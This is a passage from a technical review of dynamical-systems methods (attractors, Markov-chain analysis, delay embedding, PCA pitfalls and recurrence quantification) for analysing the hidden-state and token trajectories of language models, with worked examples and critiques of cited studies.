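Even if a model is certain to repeat itself, the cycle it repeats need not be an attractor. A toy model with the vocabulary 0 and 1 and a window of three digits has eight possible windows. Suppose its next digit is 1 if the window contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. From 001 the window goes to 011, 110, 100 and back to 001. All eight windows lie on cycles, so none approaches a cycle from outside. If someone changes the last digit of 000 to 1, the model moves to another cycle and stays there.

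Under a majority rule, the next digit is whichever is more common among the last three. The window 001 becomes 010, then 100, then 000, and stays there. Any one-digit change to 000 disappears within three steps, and the same is true of 111. So 000 and 111 each have a basin of four windows.

On a finite set, the usual definition doesn't separate the two cases, because every cycle has a neighbourhood that contains only the cycle itself. A claim about an attractor under greedy decoding therefore has to state the size of the disturbance, such as the number of tokens changed, and show that the model returns to the attractor after changes of that size. A chaotic attractor is strictly impossible here because every run ends in a cycle, although a run may look chaotic for a very long time first.

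### Sampling as a Markov chain

When a model samples, the current window determines only the probability of each next window, so the process is a Markov chain. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) work out this chain in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* for any model that generates one token at a time and deletes the oldest when the window is full. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so from any full window the model could reach any other within W steps. The model therefore cannot stay in any smaller set of windows forever. A phrase that it repeats for thousands of tokens is at most metastable, like the state near +1 in the cubic map with the larger random numbers.

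Zekri and colleagues prove that exactly one probability distribution over windows stays the same from one step to the next, and that the chain converges to it from every prompt. This stationary distribution is an attractor of a fixed rule, but the rule acts on probability distributions and has only one attractor.

After n steps, the remaining difference in any single probability is at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/W⌋ − 1)

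where ⌊n/W⌋ is the number of complete windows in n steps, and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in W steps. In a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, convergence took 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2. At 0.2, the chain had not converged after a million. For a large model the bound is almost empty. The probabilities of reaching the V^W windows add up to one, so the smallest is at most 1/V^W, or about 10^−9,628 for GPT-3. Zekri and colleagues illustrate the bound with ε at one millionth, which is impossible for a model with more than a million windows.

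Sampling also allows a random attractor. Suppose two runs start from different prompts but use the same random numbers in the same way. Eventually, some series of draws will make both runs produce the same W tokens, and they will be identical from then on, though this may again take an extremely long time.

An end-of-text token adds one more state, "stopped", which the model never leaves. If the chance of stopping is at least 0.1% at every step, at most 37% of runs get past 1,000 tokens, and fewer than one in 20,000 get past 10,000. Every run stops eventually, so "stopped" is the only attractor. Experimenters who want longer runs can forbid the token, but this changes the rule they are studying.

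Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and sets the probability of all others to zero, so the model may no longer be able to reach every window. With k = 1, this is greedy decoding. Suppose a model looks only at the last token and k is 2. After A or B, its two most probable tokens are A and B, and after C or D, they are C and D. The model then has two sets of texts that it cannot leave, one made of As and Bs and the other of Cs and Ds. Sampling from the full softmax would eventually take it from either set to the other. The number of attractors can thus depend on the sampling program even if the weights stay the same. Very small probabilities can also round to zero in a computer, which may make some windows unreachable even without top-k sampling.

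### Recovering the state from past hidden states

Sometimes one hidden state doesn't determine the next, but several consecutive states do. Delay embedding therefore replaces each state with a list of consecutive states. For example, suppose a point moves 30 degrees around a circle at each step, and an instrument records only the cosine of its angle. A reading of 0.5 could mean that the point is at 60 or −60 degrees. The next reading is 0 in the first case and 0.87 in the second, so the two readings together determine the point's position.

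Takens's theorem, published in 1981, extends this to many other systems. It assumes that the readings are exact, that the state moves through a smooth, closed and bounded space of m dimensions, and that the rule is fixed, smooth and invertible. For typical rules and typical smooth measurements, 2m + 1 successive readings identify the state. The lists of readings form a copy of the original system that differs in shape but has the same attractors and Lyapunov exponents.

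Token trajectories fail most of these conditions. The rule is not smooth, because text consists of separate symbols and a tiny change in a score can switch the next token. While the context grows, the state has no fixed space to move in. If the model deletes old tokens instead, the rule is not invertible, because two windows that differ only in their oldest token can lead to the same next window. Sampling adds random draws that a list of hidden states may not reveal. Mathematicians have extended the theorem to certain systems with noise or outside input, but anyone who relies on an extension has to check its conditions too.

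The embeddings of the last W tokens are nearly always enough to reconstruct the state, because they identify those tokens and the tokens determine the state. This takes W readings, which may be thousands, whereas delay embedding is useful when a few are enough. Jaca and colleagues average over windows of 16 tokens, a small part of a context of up to 3,096. Averaging also discards the order of the tokens in each window, so it can reduce noise without recovering the state.

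Delay embedding is most valuable when nobody can observe the full state. With a language model, experimenters usually have the whole text and can restart the model from it, or from an edited copy. What they can then claim depends on how they count time:

| Choice of time | Full state | Is the rule fixed? | Sense of attractor that can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of an ordinary transformer | Vectors at every position the token can read | No; each layer has its own weights, and the layers run out | None; only contraction over a limited number of layers |
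| Layers with shared weights, repeated without limit | Vectors at all positions | Yes | The usual sense or Milnor's, though outside the model's normal use |
| Tokens, newest hidden state only | Incomplete | No rule for this vector alone | None, unless a reconstruction of the full state is justified |
| Tokens, growing text | The whole text | Yes, but the state gets longer at every step | None in the strict sense; only a pattern in the recent text |
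| Tokens, greedy decoding, fixed window | The last W tokens | Yes | A cycle to which the model returns after edits of a stated size |
| Tokens, full-softmax sampling, fixed window | The last W tokens | The probabilities are fixed | One stationary distribution, or a random attractor for given draws; repeated passages are at most metastable |
| Tokens, top-k sampling, fixed window | The last W tokens | The probabilities are fixed | One or more sets of windows that the model cannot leave |
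| Tokens, sampling with an end-of-text token | The last W tokens, or "stopped" | The probabilities are fixed | "Stopped", if the chance of stopping never falls below some positive level |

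## Principal component analysis: what a low-dimensional picture shows

A PCA plot shows hidden states along the two or three directions in which they vary most. It shows the largest differences between them fairly well, but a system with no attractor can produce the same plot as a system with one.

### The calculation

Suppose a recording consists of four hidden states with two coordinates each: (1, 4), (3, 2), (5, 8) and (7, 6). PCA first subtracts their mean, (4, 5), a step known as centring. This leaves (−3, −1), (−1, −3), (1, 3) and (3, 1). The next step is to compute the covariance matrix

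C = (1/n) Σₜ (hₜ − h̄)(hₜ − h̄)ᵀ

where n is the number of states and h̄ is their mean. Each entry is the average product of two centred coordinates. Here the first coordinate times itself averages (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, the second also gives 5, and the first times the second averages 3.

The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions in which it stretches vectors without turning them. C takes (1, 1) to (8, 8) and (1, −1) to (2, −2), so its eigenvalues are 8 and 2. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the states along its direction, so the first component explains 8/(8 + 2) = 80% of the variance and the second explains 20%. Each state's coordinates in the plot are the dot products of the centred state with the unit-length components. The four states are at −2.8, −2.8, 2.8 and 2.8 along the first component, and at −1.4, 1.4, −1.4 and 1.4 along the second.

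The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues λₖ into a count of effective dimensions:

PR = (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ²

If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is m. In the example it is 10²/(64 + 4), or about 1.5 rather than 2, because the second direction has less variance than the first.

The covariance matrix is a sum over the states, so it does not depend on their order. All 24 orders of these four states give the same components, shares and participation ratio. Only the line joining the points in the plot would change. The number of states also limits the result for any model, since n centred states can vary along at most n − 1 directions. A layer trajectory of 64 points in Llama 3.1 8B therefore occupies at most 63 of its 4,096 dimensions.

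### Personas and reasoning texts

Researchers often describe the hidden states of language models as low-dimensional, but they apply PCA to different sets of vectors. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the personas a model can adopt by asking Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as an editor or a jester. They generated 1,200 responses per role. For the roles that a model expressed well enough, they averaged its middle-layer hidden states over the response tokens. This gave 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama, and PCA needed 4, 8 and 19 components respectively to explain 70% of the variance.

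In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as a bard or a ghost to roles such as an evaluator or a consultant. The model's default Assistant persona lay near the evaluator and consultant end. These components describe differences between averages, and averaging removes most of what varies within a response. The components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance when Lu and colleagues applied them to 18,777 ordinary chat responses.

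*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) pools about 9,800 trajectories from eight models, with one hidden state per sentence, and finds that 40 components explain about 50% of the variance. Forty is few compared with the thousands of coordinates in a hidden state, but those components leave out about half of the variance.

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) recorded the final-layer hidden states of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, as they wrote more than 25,000 reasoning texts. For legal problems, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, which Anderson describes as legal reasoning "crystallizing". But the calculation used only the hidden state of the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, so it measures how much each model's starting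 states vary across problems. For mathematics, the number was 501 in both models, so the calculation may have had an upper limit near that number.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) follows averaged first-layer states over the rounds of a game. The first component explained 27.8% of the variance when the model reasoned little and 19.6% when it reasoned more. The paper interprets the lower percentage as richer dynamics. But the first four components together explained about 64% and 61%, so the two conditions differed mainly in how the variance was divided among those four.

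### The same picture from a random walk

A random walk adds a fresh random vector to the current state at each step, and nothing draws it back to where it has been. Even so, PCA makes it look low-dimensional and orderly. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that in a long walk with many more dimensions than steps, component k explains a share of the variance equal to

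6 / (π²k²)

For a walk that takes every step in a new direction, the first principal component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first twelve together explain about 95%. These shares give a participation ratio of 2.5 effective dimensions.

The proof relies on random vectors being nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. If each step has length one, the dot product of two states is roughly the number of steps they have in common, which for states 30 and 50 is 30. The table of dot products between all pairs of states is therefore almost the same for every walk. After centring, this table has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a constant factor, and the kth largest is proportional to 1/k². Dividing each 1/k² by the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 gives the shares above.

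The table's eigenvectors also determine the shape of the plot. At step t of an n-step walk, the position along component k is proportional to

cos(πkt/n)

The walk moves from one end of the first component to the other, and goes out and back along the second. Because cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give more elaborate smooth shapes, known as Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match with these curves. The return along the second component could be mistaken for a recovery, but the walk ends far from its starting point.

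A variance share is hard to interpret by itself because systems that behave differently can have almost the same share. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) plots 513 successive states of a network that repeatedly updates its state as it solves a maze. The first two components explain 77.0% of the variance, close to the 76% that the formula for a random walk gives. However, the network's path repeatedly moves between two regions of the plot, whereas a random walk traces a parabola.

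Adding a pull towards a centre makes the variance less concentrated. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed the rule

x′ = (1 − α)x + random vector

where α is the strength of the pull towards 0. Without the random vector, 0 would be an attractor for any α between 0 and 2. With it, a state that starts at 0 in a very high-dimensional space first moves away like a random walk, then wanders at a roughly constant distance from the centre. That distance is about 1/√(α(2 − α)) typical step lengths, or 7 when α is 0.01. With α at 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the first component explains only about 2% of the variance and the participation ratio is about 100. In this comparison, the system with attraction looks much less low-dimensional than the one without it.

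A random walk is not the right comparison for every trajectory. Anderson measured the cosine between each step of a token trajectory and the next, and found about −0.4 for every subject and both models. *The Geometry of Thought* treats this as a sign of oscillation. A random walk would give 0, because its steps are unrelated. A sequence of unrelated states would give −0.5, because consecutive steps share a state, which is added in the first step and subtracted in the second. The final-layer token trajectories are therefore closer to unrelated states than to a random walk.

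Layer trajectories are more like a random walk because each block adds its output to a running sum. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* warns about plots of these trajectories where one component seems to develop with depth while another peaks in the middle layers and then fades, because the first two components of a random walk have the same pattern. In the post's simulations, a walk in 5 dimensions looks random when plotted, but one in 500 dimensions looks purposeful.

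Researchers can test for this effect by simulating random walks with the same step sizes as their data. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) does this for trajectories from token compression, a method for packing a text into very few input vectors. It shuffles the sizes of the real steps, gives each a random direction and adds them up. For a model with 135 million parameters, the real trajectories needed 13.1 components on average to explain 99% of the variance, and the random ones needed 14.7, so most of the low dimensionality would appear in any running sum. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real trajectories spread over more dimensions than the random walks, needing 82.8 components compared with 51.3.

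Economists see the same problem in data that drift over time. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) showed that a few components can account for nearly all the variation in such data even if the variables have no common causes, and that standard criteria for counting those causes then give the wrong answer. In a simulation in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026), three components seemed to explain 38% of the variance of 100 independent variables.

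### Phantom oscillations

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that PCA can produce oscillating components from smooth data that contain no oscillations. A commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), explains that these components appear when signals change smoothly over time or space, or when they are shifted copies of one brief signal. Very different data sets can therefore have similar components.

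The case of shifted copies is easy to work out. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* imagines many neurons that all produce the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each with a slightly different delay. For a small time shift τ,

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τ z′(t)

The slope z′ is positive while the bell rises and negative while it falls. PCA finds one component shaped like the bell and another shaped like its slope. The second component looks like one cycle of a wave, even though every neuron's activity rose and fell only once. Hidden-state coordinates that peaked at slightly different layers would give the same result.

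A turning point in a PCA plot can still mark a real change, but it needs support from another measurement. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) plots how the outputs of small transformers changed during training. Some of the curves turn along the second component, and the paper treats the turn as meaningful only because the models' error on unfamiliar tasks reached its minimum at the same time.

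The leading components may also mainly reflect how far a process has run. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) examines COCONUT and CODI, two methods that let a model reason in vectors instead of written words. In both methods, the leading components reflected the step number rather than the type of problem. In one method, the average paths of correct and incorrect runs followed nearly the same zigzag.

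### Trajectories that merge only in the plot

A projection can also make separate trajectories seem to meet. Consider a state with three coordinates that follows the rule

x′ = 0.8x

y′ = 0.8y

z′ = z + 0.2(z − z³)

The x and y coordinates shrink to 0, and z follows the cubic map with attractors at −1 and +1. Suppose four runs of 20 steps start at (10, 0, 0.1), (−10, 0, 0.1), (0, 5, −0.1) and (0, −5, −0.1). By symmetry, the principal components are the three coordinate axes, with x explaining 76% of the variance, y 19% and z 5%.

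The system has two attractors. Two of the four runs end near (0, 0, 1) and the other two near (0, 0, −1). A plot of the first two components contains 95% of the variance but shows all four runs converging on one point, because it leaves out the third coordinate, which distinguishes the attractors. PCA ranks directions by variance, and a direction with little variance can still determine where a trajectory ends.

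In the maze study in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, the plot's background shows which answer the network would give at each point of the plane with all other components held at their mean. Two states at the same point could still lead to different answers because their other components can differ, so the paper also reports the network's answers at the actual states. These confirm that the trajectory visits both answer regions.

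Projection can distort the apparent rule that carries states from one layer to the next, as well as the path they follow. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, built 25,268 averaged layer trajectories from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and reduced their 768 coordinates to 16 principal components. A curved rule predicted the steps between layers better than an affine one, which only stretches, rotates and shifts the states. Quemy then made artificial steps that were affine in all 768 coordinates, apart from noise. After projection, the curved rule still predicted these steps better than the affine rule at all 12 transitions between layers. Most of the curvature in the projected steps came from the shape of the cloud of points.

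A shrinking cloud can arise in the same way. Quemy fitted a rule to the 16 coordinates and applied it repeatedly from real starting states, adding random noise at each step. Halfway through the network, the simulated states were only about half as spread out as the real ones. When each simulated token instead kept the deviations of one real token from layer to layer, the spread stayed close to the real value until the final step. The states had appeared to contract because the fitted rule left out lasting differences between tokens.

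Trajectories across tokens can also converge because the texts become similar. Anderson's prompts for legal problems required a fixed phrase such as "Verdict:" before the answer. In the larger model, the directions from first to last hidden state for these problems were closely aligned, with an average cosine of 0.94 to their common direction. Similar final tokens could explain part of this alignment. A test for attraction would have to vary the format or compare states at points where the recent tokens differ.

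### Large coordinates, centring and the choice of data

In many trained transformers, a few residual-stream coordinates take values far larger than the rest, often at the first token of a text. PCA works with squared distances, so these coordinates can dominate the result. Suppose a hidden state has 1,536 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1. All directions then have equal variance, and the participation ratio is 1,536. If one coordinate also jumps by 500 at one token in every hundred, its variance rises to about 2,476. It now accounts for 62% of the total variance, and the participation ratio falls to 2.6, although the other 1,535 coordinates vary as before.

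Leaving out the first token may remove the effect. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before PCA can also help, but it gives coordinates that are mostly noise the same weight as the others. Neither choice is always right, so a claim about low dimension is stronger if it holds under both.

If the data are not centred, the first component tends to point from the origin towards the mean of the data, and its share of the "variance" includes the mean's distance from the origin. For uncentred random walks, *Structural coarse-graining enables noise-robust functional connectivity and reveals hidden inter-subject variability* (2026) gives eigenvalues proportional to 1/(k − ½)². The first component then accounts for 81% of the total, compared with 61% after centring.

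Researchers also have to decide which mean to subtract. If they pool trajectories from two very different prompts and subtract the overall mean, the first component will mostly separate the prompts. Subtracting each trajectory's own mean removes that difference and shows how the states move within each text. But it also removes any evidence that the two trajectories settled in different places, and a search for several attractors needs that evidence.

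Principal components are fitted to a particular dataset and may describe other data badly. Quemy fitted one set of 16 components to all the layers together, after rescaling each layer because hidden states grow with depth. The components kept 82.7% of the pooled variance, but only 12% of the variance at the first recording point and 52% at the last. Two layers could therefore look equally compact in such a plot even though the projection discards a much larger share of the variance in one of them. The picture also depends on when the states are recorded. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure*, evenly spaced training checkpoints give noticeably different curves from checkpoints concentrated early in training.

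### Coordinates and dimension

PCA can still provide useful coordinates for an experiment. Lu and colleagues used the persona components to form a hypothesis about which direction makes a model more or less like its usual Assistant. They defined that direction separately, by subtracting the average of the role vectors from the average state of the default Assistant. In the middle layers, the cosine between this direction and the first component was above 0.71. Steering the models slightly away from the Assistant along this direction made them more willing to adopt other identities. This showed that the direction affects behaviour, which the variance share could not have shown. Fernando and Guitchounts likewise used a plane of two components to choose where to displace hidden states.

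A test for attraction that uses a plane of principal components should still measure distances in all the hidden-state coordinates, because a displaced state could return within the plane while moving away in another direction. Fitting the components to one set of runs and testing on another also keeps the choice of axes from depending on the result.

PCA also estimates dimension, but the result depends on the criterion. For the random walk above, the participation ratio is 2.5, while explaining 95% of the variance takes 12 components and 99% takes about 60. PCA counts only straight directions, so it needs two components for a circle, which is a one-dimensional curve. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds an estimate based on distances between neighbouring hidden states. In Anderson's data, a similar estimate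 gave about 15 to 25 dimensions for starting states that needed hundreds of principal components. Neither estimate shows whether a trajectory returns to earlier states, because both methods ignore the order of the recorded states.

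## Recurrence quantification: what returning to earlier states shows

Recurrence quantification analysis (RQA) compares every recorded state with every other and keeps track of when each occurred, so it can detect repetition, which PCA cannot. But many systems repeat themselves without having an attractor, and some ways of doing the calculation count returns in a trajectory that never revisits an earlier state.

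### The recurrence matrix and its statistics

Eckmann, Oliffson Kamphorst and Ruelle (1987), in *Recurrence Plots of Dynamical Systems*, introduced a two-dimensional picture that works for a trajectory in any number of dimensions. For a trajectory of N states, the recurrence matrix has the entries

Rᵢⱼ = 1 if the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ is at most ε, and 0 otherwise

where ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The recurrence plot has a dot wherever the matrix has a 1. Every state is at distance zero from itself, so the main diagonal is always full, and most statistics leave it out.

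The simplest case is a sequence of symbols in which only identical symbols count as close. For ABCABCAB, the part of the matrix above the main diagonal is:

| | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | | | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A** | | | | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | | | | | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
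| **C** | | | | | | – | 0 | 0 |
| **A** | | | | | | | – | 0 |
| **B** | | | | | | | | – |

Seven of the 28 pairs are recurrence points. Five of them form a diagonal line, because the first five letters, ABCAB, appear again three places later. The other two form a shorter line, because the opening AB appears again at the end. A diagonal line always means that one stretch of the trajectory passes through states close to those of another stretch, in the same order.

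At first, researchers judged these plots by eye. Marwan (2017), in *Historical Review of Recurrence Plots*, recounts how Zbilut and Webber began in the late 1980s to replace visual judgement with numbers, and *Averaged Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2022) dates RQA itself to their work of 1992. Most of their statistics use P(l), the number of diagonal lines of length l, and ignore lines below a minimum length. Laminarity came later. *Recurrence Plot Based Measures of Complexity* introduced it in 2002 for heartbeat data, using P(v), the number of vertical lines of length v. The table gives the values for ABCABCAB with two choices of minimum length:

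| Statistic | Definition | Minimum length 3 | Minimum length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence rate | Σ Rᵢⱼ / N(N − 1), without the main diagonal | 25% | 25% |
| Determinism | Σ l P(l) / Σ Rᵢⱼ | 5/7, or 71% | 7/7, or 100% |
| Laminarity | Σ v P(v) / Σ Rᵢⱼ | 0% | 0% |
| Line-length entropy | −Σ p(l) ln p(l), where p(l) is the share of lines with length l | 0 | 0.69 |
| Longest line | The largest l | 5 | 5 |

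A vertical line means that the trajectory stays close to one of its states for several steps in a row. ABCABCAB never does this, so its laminarity is zero. For AAAABBBB, with a minimum line length of 3 and the main diagonal left out, laminarity and determinism are both 50%. Keeping the main diagonal raises laminarity to 100%. A trajectory that stays in one state forms diagonal lines as well as vertical ones, so high determinism can come from a repeated sequence or from a single state that lasts.

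### Repetition without attraction

Dale, Duran and Coco (2018), in *Dynamic Natural Language Processing with Recurrence Quantification Analysis*, proved that determinism measures repeated phrases in a text when each recurrence in the plot means that the same word occurs twice. The recurrence rate then depends only on how often each word occurs, and determinism is the share of recurrences that fall inside repeated sequences of words. Across 1,000 random strings, determinism rose with compressibility.

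Dale and colleagues also analysed 5,000-word passages from 6,408 books in Project Gutenberg, an online library. *A Kindergarten Story*, a children's book from 1906, had the highest determinism. The longest word-for-word repetition averaged 14 words in fairy tales, 11 in poetry and 7 in science fiction. A writer who chooses to repeat a refrain produces such scores. They are not evidence that the text would return to its refrain if someone changed a few sentences, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

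The same problem arises in systems with an exact rule. Suppose a point moves 30 degrees round a circle at each step, so it returns to its starting place every 12 steps. In a recording of 100 steps, every recurrence point lies on a long diagonal line, so determinism is 100%. But if something pushes the point 5 degrees forward, it still repeats every 12 steps and stays 5 degrees ahead of its old path forever instead of recovering from the push.

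Recurrence was first proved for conservative systems, such as bodies moving under gravity without friction. Poincaré showed in the nineteenth century that such a system returns infinitely often, and arbitrarily closely, to almost any starting state. Conservative systems preserve volume in the space of states, so a region of starting states can't shrink onto a smaller attractor.

A recurrence matrix records which states in a run are close to each other, but not where those states are. In the cubic map with attractors at −1 and +1, the runs from 0.1 and −0.1 are mirror images, so the distances between states are the same within each run. Their recurrence matrices are therefore identical, although the runs settle on different attractors. A cross recurrence plot can distinguish them because it marks when a state in one run is close to a state in another. It could also show whether runs from many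 different starts end in the same region, which is closer to the evidence needed to support an attractor claim.

Random processes can score high too. Marwan (2010), in *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis*, considers the rule

xₜ = 0.8xₜ₋₁ + 0.3xₜ₋₂ − 0.25xₜ₋₃ + 0.9ξₜ

where ξₜ is a fresh random number at each step. With delay embedding and a recurrence rate of 10%, this process has a determinism of 0.6. Marwan concludes that high determinism is necessary for a deterministic rule but does not prove one. It does not separate periodic from chaotic motion either. In the Rössler system, a standard three-variable model of chaos, determinism stays near 0.94 as the motion changes from one to the other, because the trajectory is smooth in both cases.

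### How close counts as a return

All of these statistics depend on the threshold. Marwan lists several rules of thumb, including a few per cent of the largest distance in the recording, at least five times the size of the measurement noise, and whatever value gives a recurrence rate of about 1%. *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (2026) reports that researchers often start with a fixed distance and check that the recurrence rate falls between 2% and 5%. The two studies of language-model hidden states discussed below used rates of 3%, 5% and 10%.

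The threshold matters even when there is no pattern to find. If recurrence points fall at random with rate r, the share that happens to lie on diagonal lines of three or more is roughly

1 − (1 + 2r)(1 − r)²

Determinism is the share of recurrent points that lie on diagonal lines of at least a chosen minimum length. For random data and a minimum length of 3, it is 0.3% at a recurrence rate of 3%, 2.8% at 10% and 22% at 30%. With a minimum length of 2, determinism at a recurrence rate of 10% rises to 19%. Two studies of equally random data can therefore report very different determinism if they use different recurrence rates or minimum lengths.

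Researchers fix either the distance threshold or the recurrence rate, and the other then depends on the data. In *Dimension-scalable recurrence threshold estimation*, Krämer, Donner and colleagues (2018) recommend fixing the rate when the number of dimensions is large or changes between comparisons. This means marking a fixed share of all pairs, starting with the closest. If a state has m independent coordinates, the spread of the distances relative to their average shrinks as 1/√m. When m is large, all pairs are therefore almost equally far apart, and a threshold set at a fraction of the average distance leaves the recurrence plot nearly blank.

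Fixing the recurrence rate, for example by counting the closest 10% of pairs as recurrences, puts points on the plot even if the trajectory never returns to an earlier state. Studies of hidden states often use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so perpendicular vectors are at distance 1. For random vectors with 1,536 independent coordinates, the cosine typically differs from zero by only about 0.026. The closest 10% of pairs are those at a distance below about 0.97, so they count as recurrences although they are almost perpendicular. Real hidden states vary in fewer directions and are less uniform, but a fixed rate of 10% alone doesn't show whether the marked pairs are at a distance of 0.05 or 0.97. A study that fixes the rate can settle this by also reporting the threshold distance.

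Another problem is that slow movement can produce recurrences without any return to an earlier state, because positions close in time are also close in space. For example, if a point moves steadily along a straight line for 1,000 steps, the closest 10% of pairs are those up to about 51 steps apart. These pairs form a solid band along the main diagonal of the recurrence plot. The band contains unbroken diagonal lines and long vertical ones, so determinism is 100% and laminarity is nearly as high, even though the point never returns.

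The usual remedy is a Theiler window, a band around the main diagonal that the calculation leaves out. It should be wider than the time over which the trajectory stays close to itself merely because it moves slowly. A fixed recurrence rate can undo this correction. In the straight-line example, leaving out the first 51 steps on either side of the diagonal removes every recurrence if the threshold stays the same. But if the software recomputes the threshold to restore a rate of 10%, it marks the next-closest pairs as recurrences, and the band reappears further from the diagonal.

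The right window width also depends on how much text each step covers. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) uses a window of 3, a recurrence rate of 10% and a minimum line length of 2 to analyse text written by language models. Its trajectory has one vector for every 1,000 characters, computed by a separate embedding model, so the window covers several paragraphs. In a trajectory with one vector per token, the same window would cover three tokens.

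Slow drift can also make the statistics vary when the rule has not changed. Marwan divides 1,000 steps of the process

xₜ = 0.95xₜ₋₁ + 0.05xₜ₋₂ + 0.9ξₜ

into four equal segments and analyses each separately. Their determinism is 0.62, 0.74, 0.48 and 0.79. Computing the matrix once for the whole series and then looking at the same four segments gives 0.81, 0.81, 0.69 and 0.95. Marwan describes the process as stationary, but the first two coefficients add up to one, which makes it wander like a random walk. In either case, a single fixed rule produced all the variation.

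### Recurrences in the solving of logic puzzles

*Is my model “mind blurting”?*, by Pham, Jafari and Salim, is the largest application of RQA to the hidden states of a language model. They wanted to measure how a model reasons without relying on the content of its text or just counting its tokens. They used ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which a solver uses clues to match features to houses. A puzzle with N houses and M features per house has (N!)^M possible assignments, which is 8 for two houses and three features and 331,776 for four houses and four features.

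DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempted 40 puzzles at each of nine sizes, ten times per puzzle, at a temperature of 0.6. It produced 3,600 reasoning texts, and 1,814 of them reached the correct answer. The model solved 94% of the smallest puzzles but only 2% of those with four houses and four features. Pham and colleagues recorded the last-layer hidden state of every generated token and measured cosine distances between these states. They set the recurrence threshold at the 10th percentile of those distances and the minimum line length at 3.

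They then computed determinism, laminarity and line-length entropy for each whole text and in 150-token windows that advanced 15 tokens at a time. The windows gave a series of values for each statistic, from which they took the mean, the standard deviation, the slope and an exponent from detrended fluctuation analysis, a method that measures how far fluctuations persist over long stretches. They trained classifiers on these numbers to predict the size of the puzzle and whether the answer was correct. All ten attempts at a puzzle went into either the training data or the test data, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising a puzzle from the training data.

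| Information given to the classifier | Puzzle size, nine options | Correct or incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 29.0% | 85.6% |
| Recurrence statistics for the whole text | 16.8% | 55.0% |
| Windowed statistics, logistic regression | 29.5% | 81.2% |
| Windowed statistics, random forest | 36.9% | 85.0% |

Guessing would identify the size 11% of the time. The windowed statistics beat length by 8 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the eight test splits. The gain appeared only with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees and can use interactions between its inputs. With logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of its inputs, the same statistics did about as well as length. In predicting correctness, they were no better than length with either classifier, because long texts were usually failures.

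The most useful single input was the standard deviation of determinism, which measures how much repetition varied between windows. Pham and colleagues infer that harder puzzles make the model alternate between periods with and without structured repetition. They also interpret laminarity as stalling, where the model keeps re-evaluating the same constraints. The classification results do not test either interpretation. Determinism can vary a great deal between windows even under one fixed rule, as it does in Marwan's random process. The calculation here also excluded only the main diagonal, so some vertical lines may come from neighbouring tokens.

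Much of the signal could also come from the text. A solution for two houses with five features each probably lists items in a different pattern from one for five houses with two features, and repeated wording produces similar hidden states. Applying the same statistics to the tokens, as Dale and colleagues did with words, would measure how much the hidden states add. The windowed statistics may also partly reflect length, since a longer text has more windows, which makes the estimates steadier. A classifier given both length and the windowed statistics would show how much the two overlap.

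RQA could still be useful as a monitor. Pham and colleagues suggest using it to decide when a model should stop reasoning or go back to an earlier step, which requires only a statistic that predicts trouble. An attractor claim would need further evidence, such as different attempts converging. The ten attempts at each puzzle could have provided some of that evidence, but the study analyzed each attempt separately.

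### Recurrence plots under greedy decoding

Jaca and colleagues make the stronger claim that their recurrence plots show a structural similarity to the Lorenz system, a model of convection with a well-known chaotic attractor. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with greedy decoding and a context of 3,096 tokens. They gave it prompts that call for long answers, such as a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel, and recorded the hidden state of each new token after every layer. The plots use cosine distance and a recurrence rate fixed at 3% or 5%.

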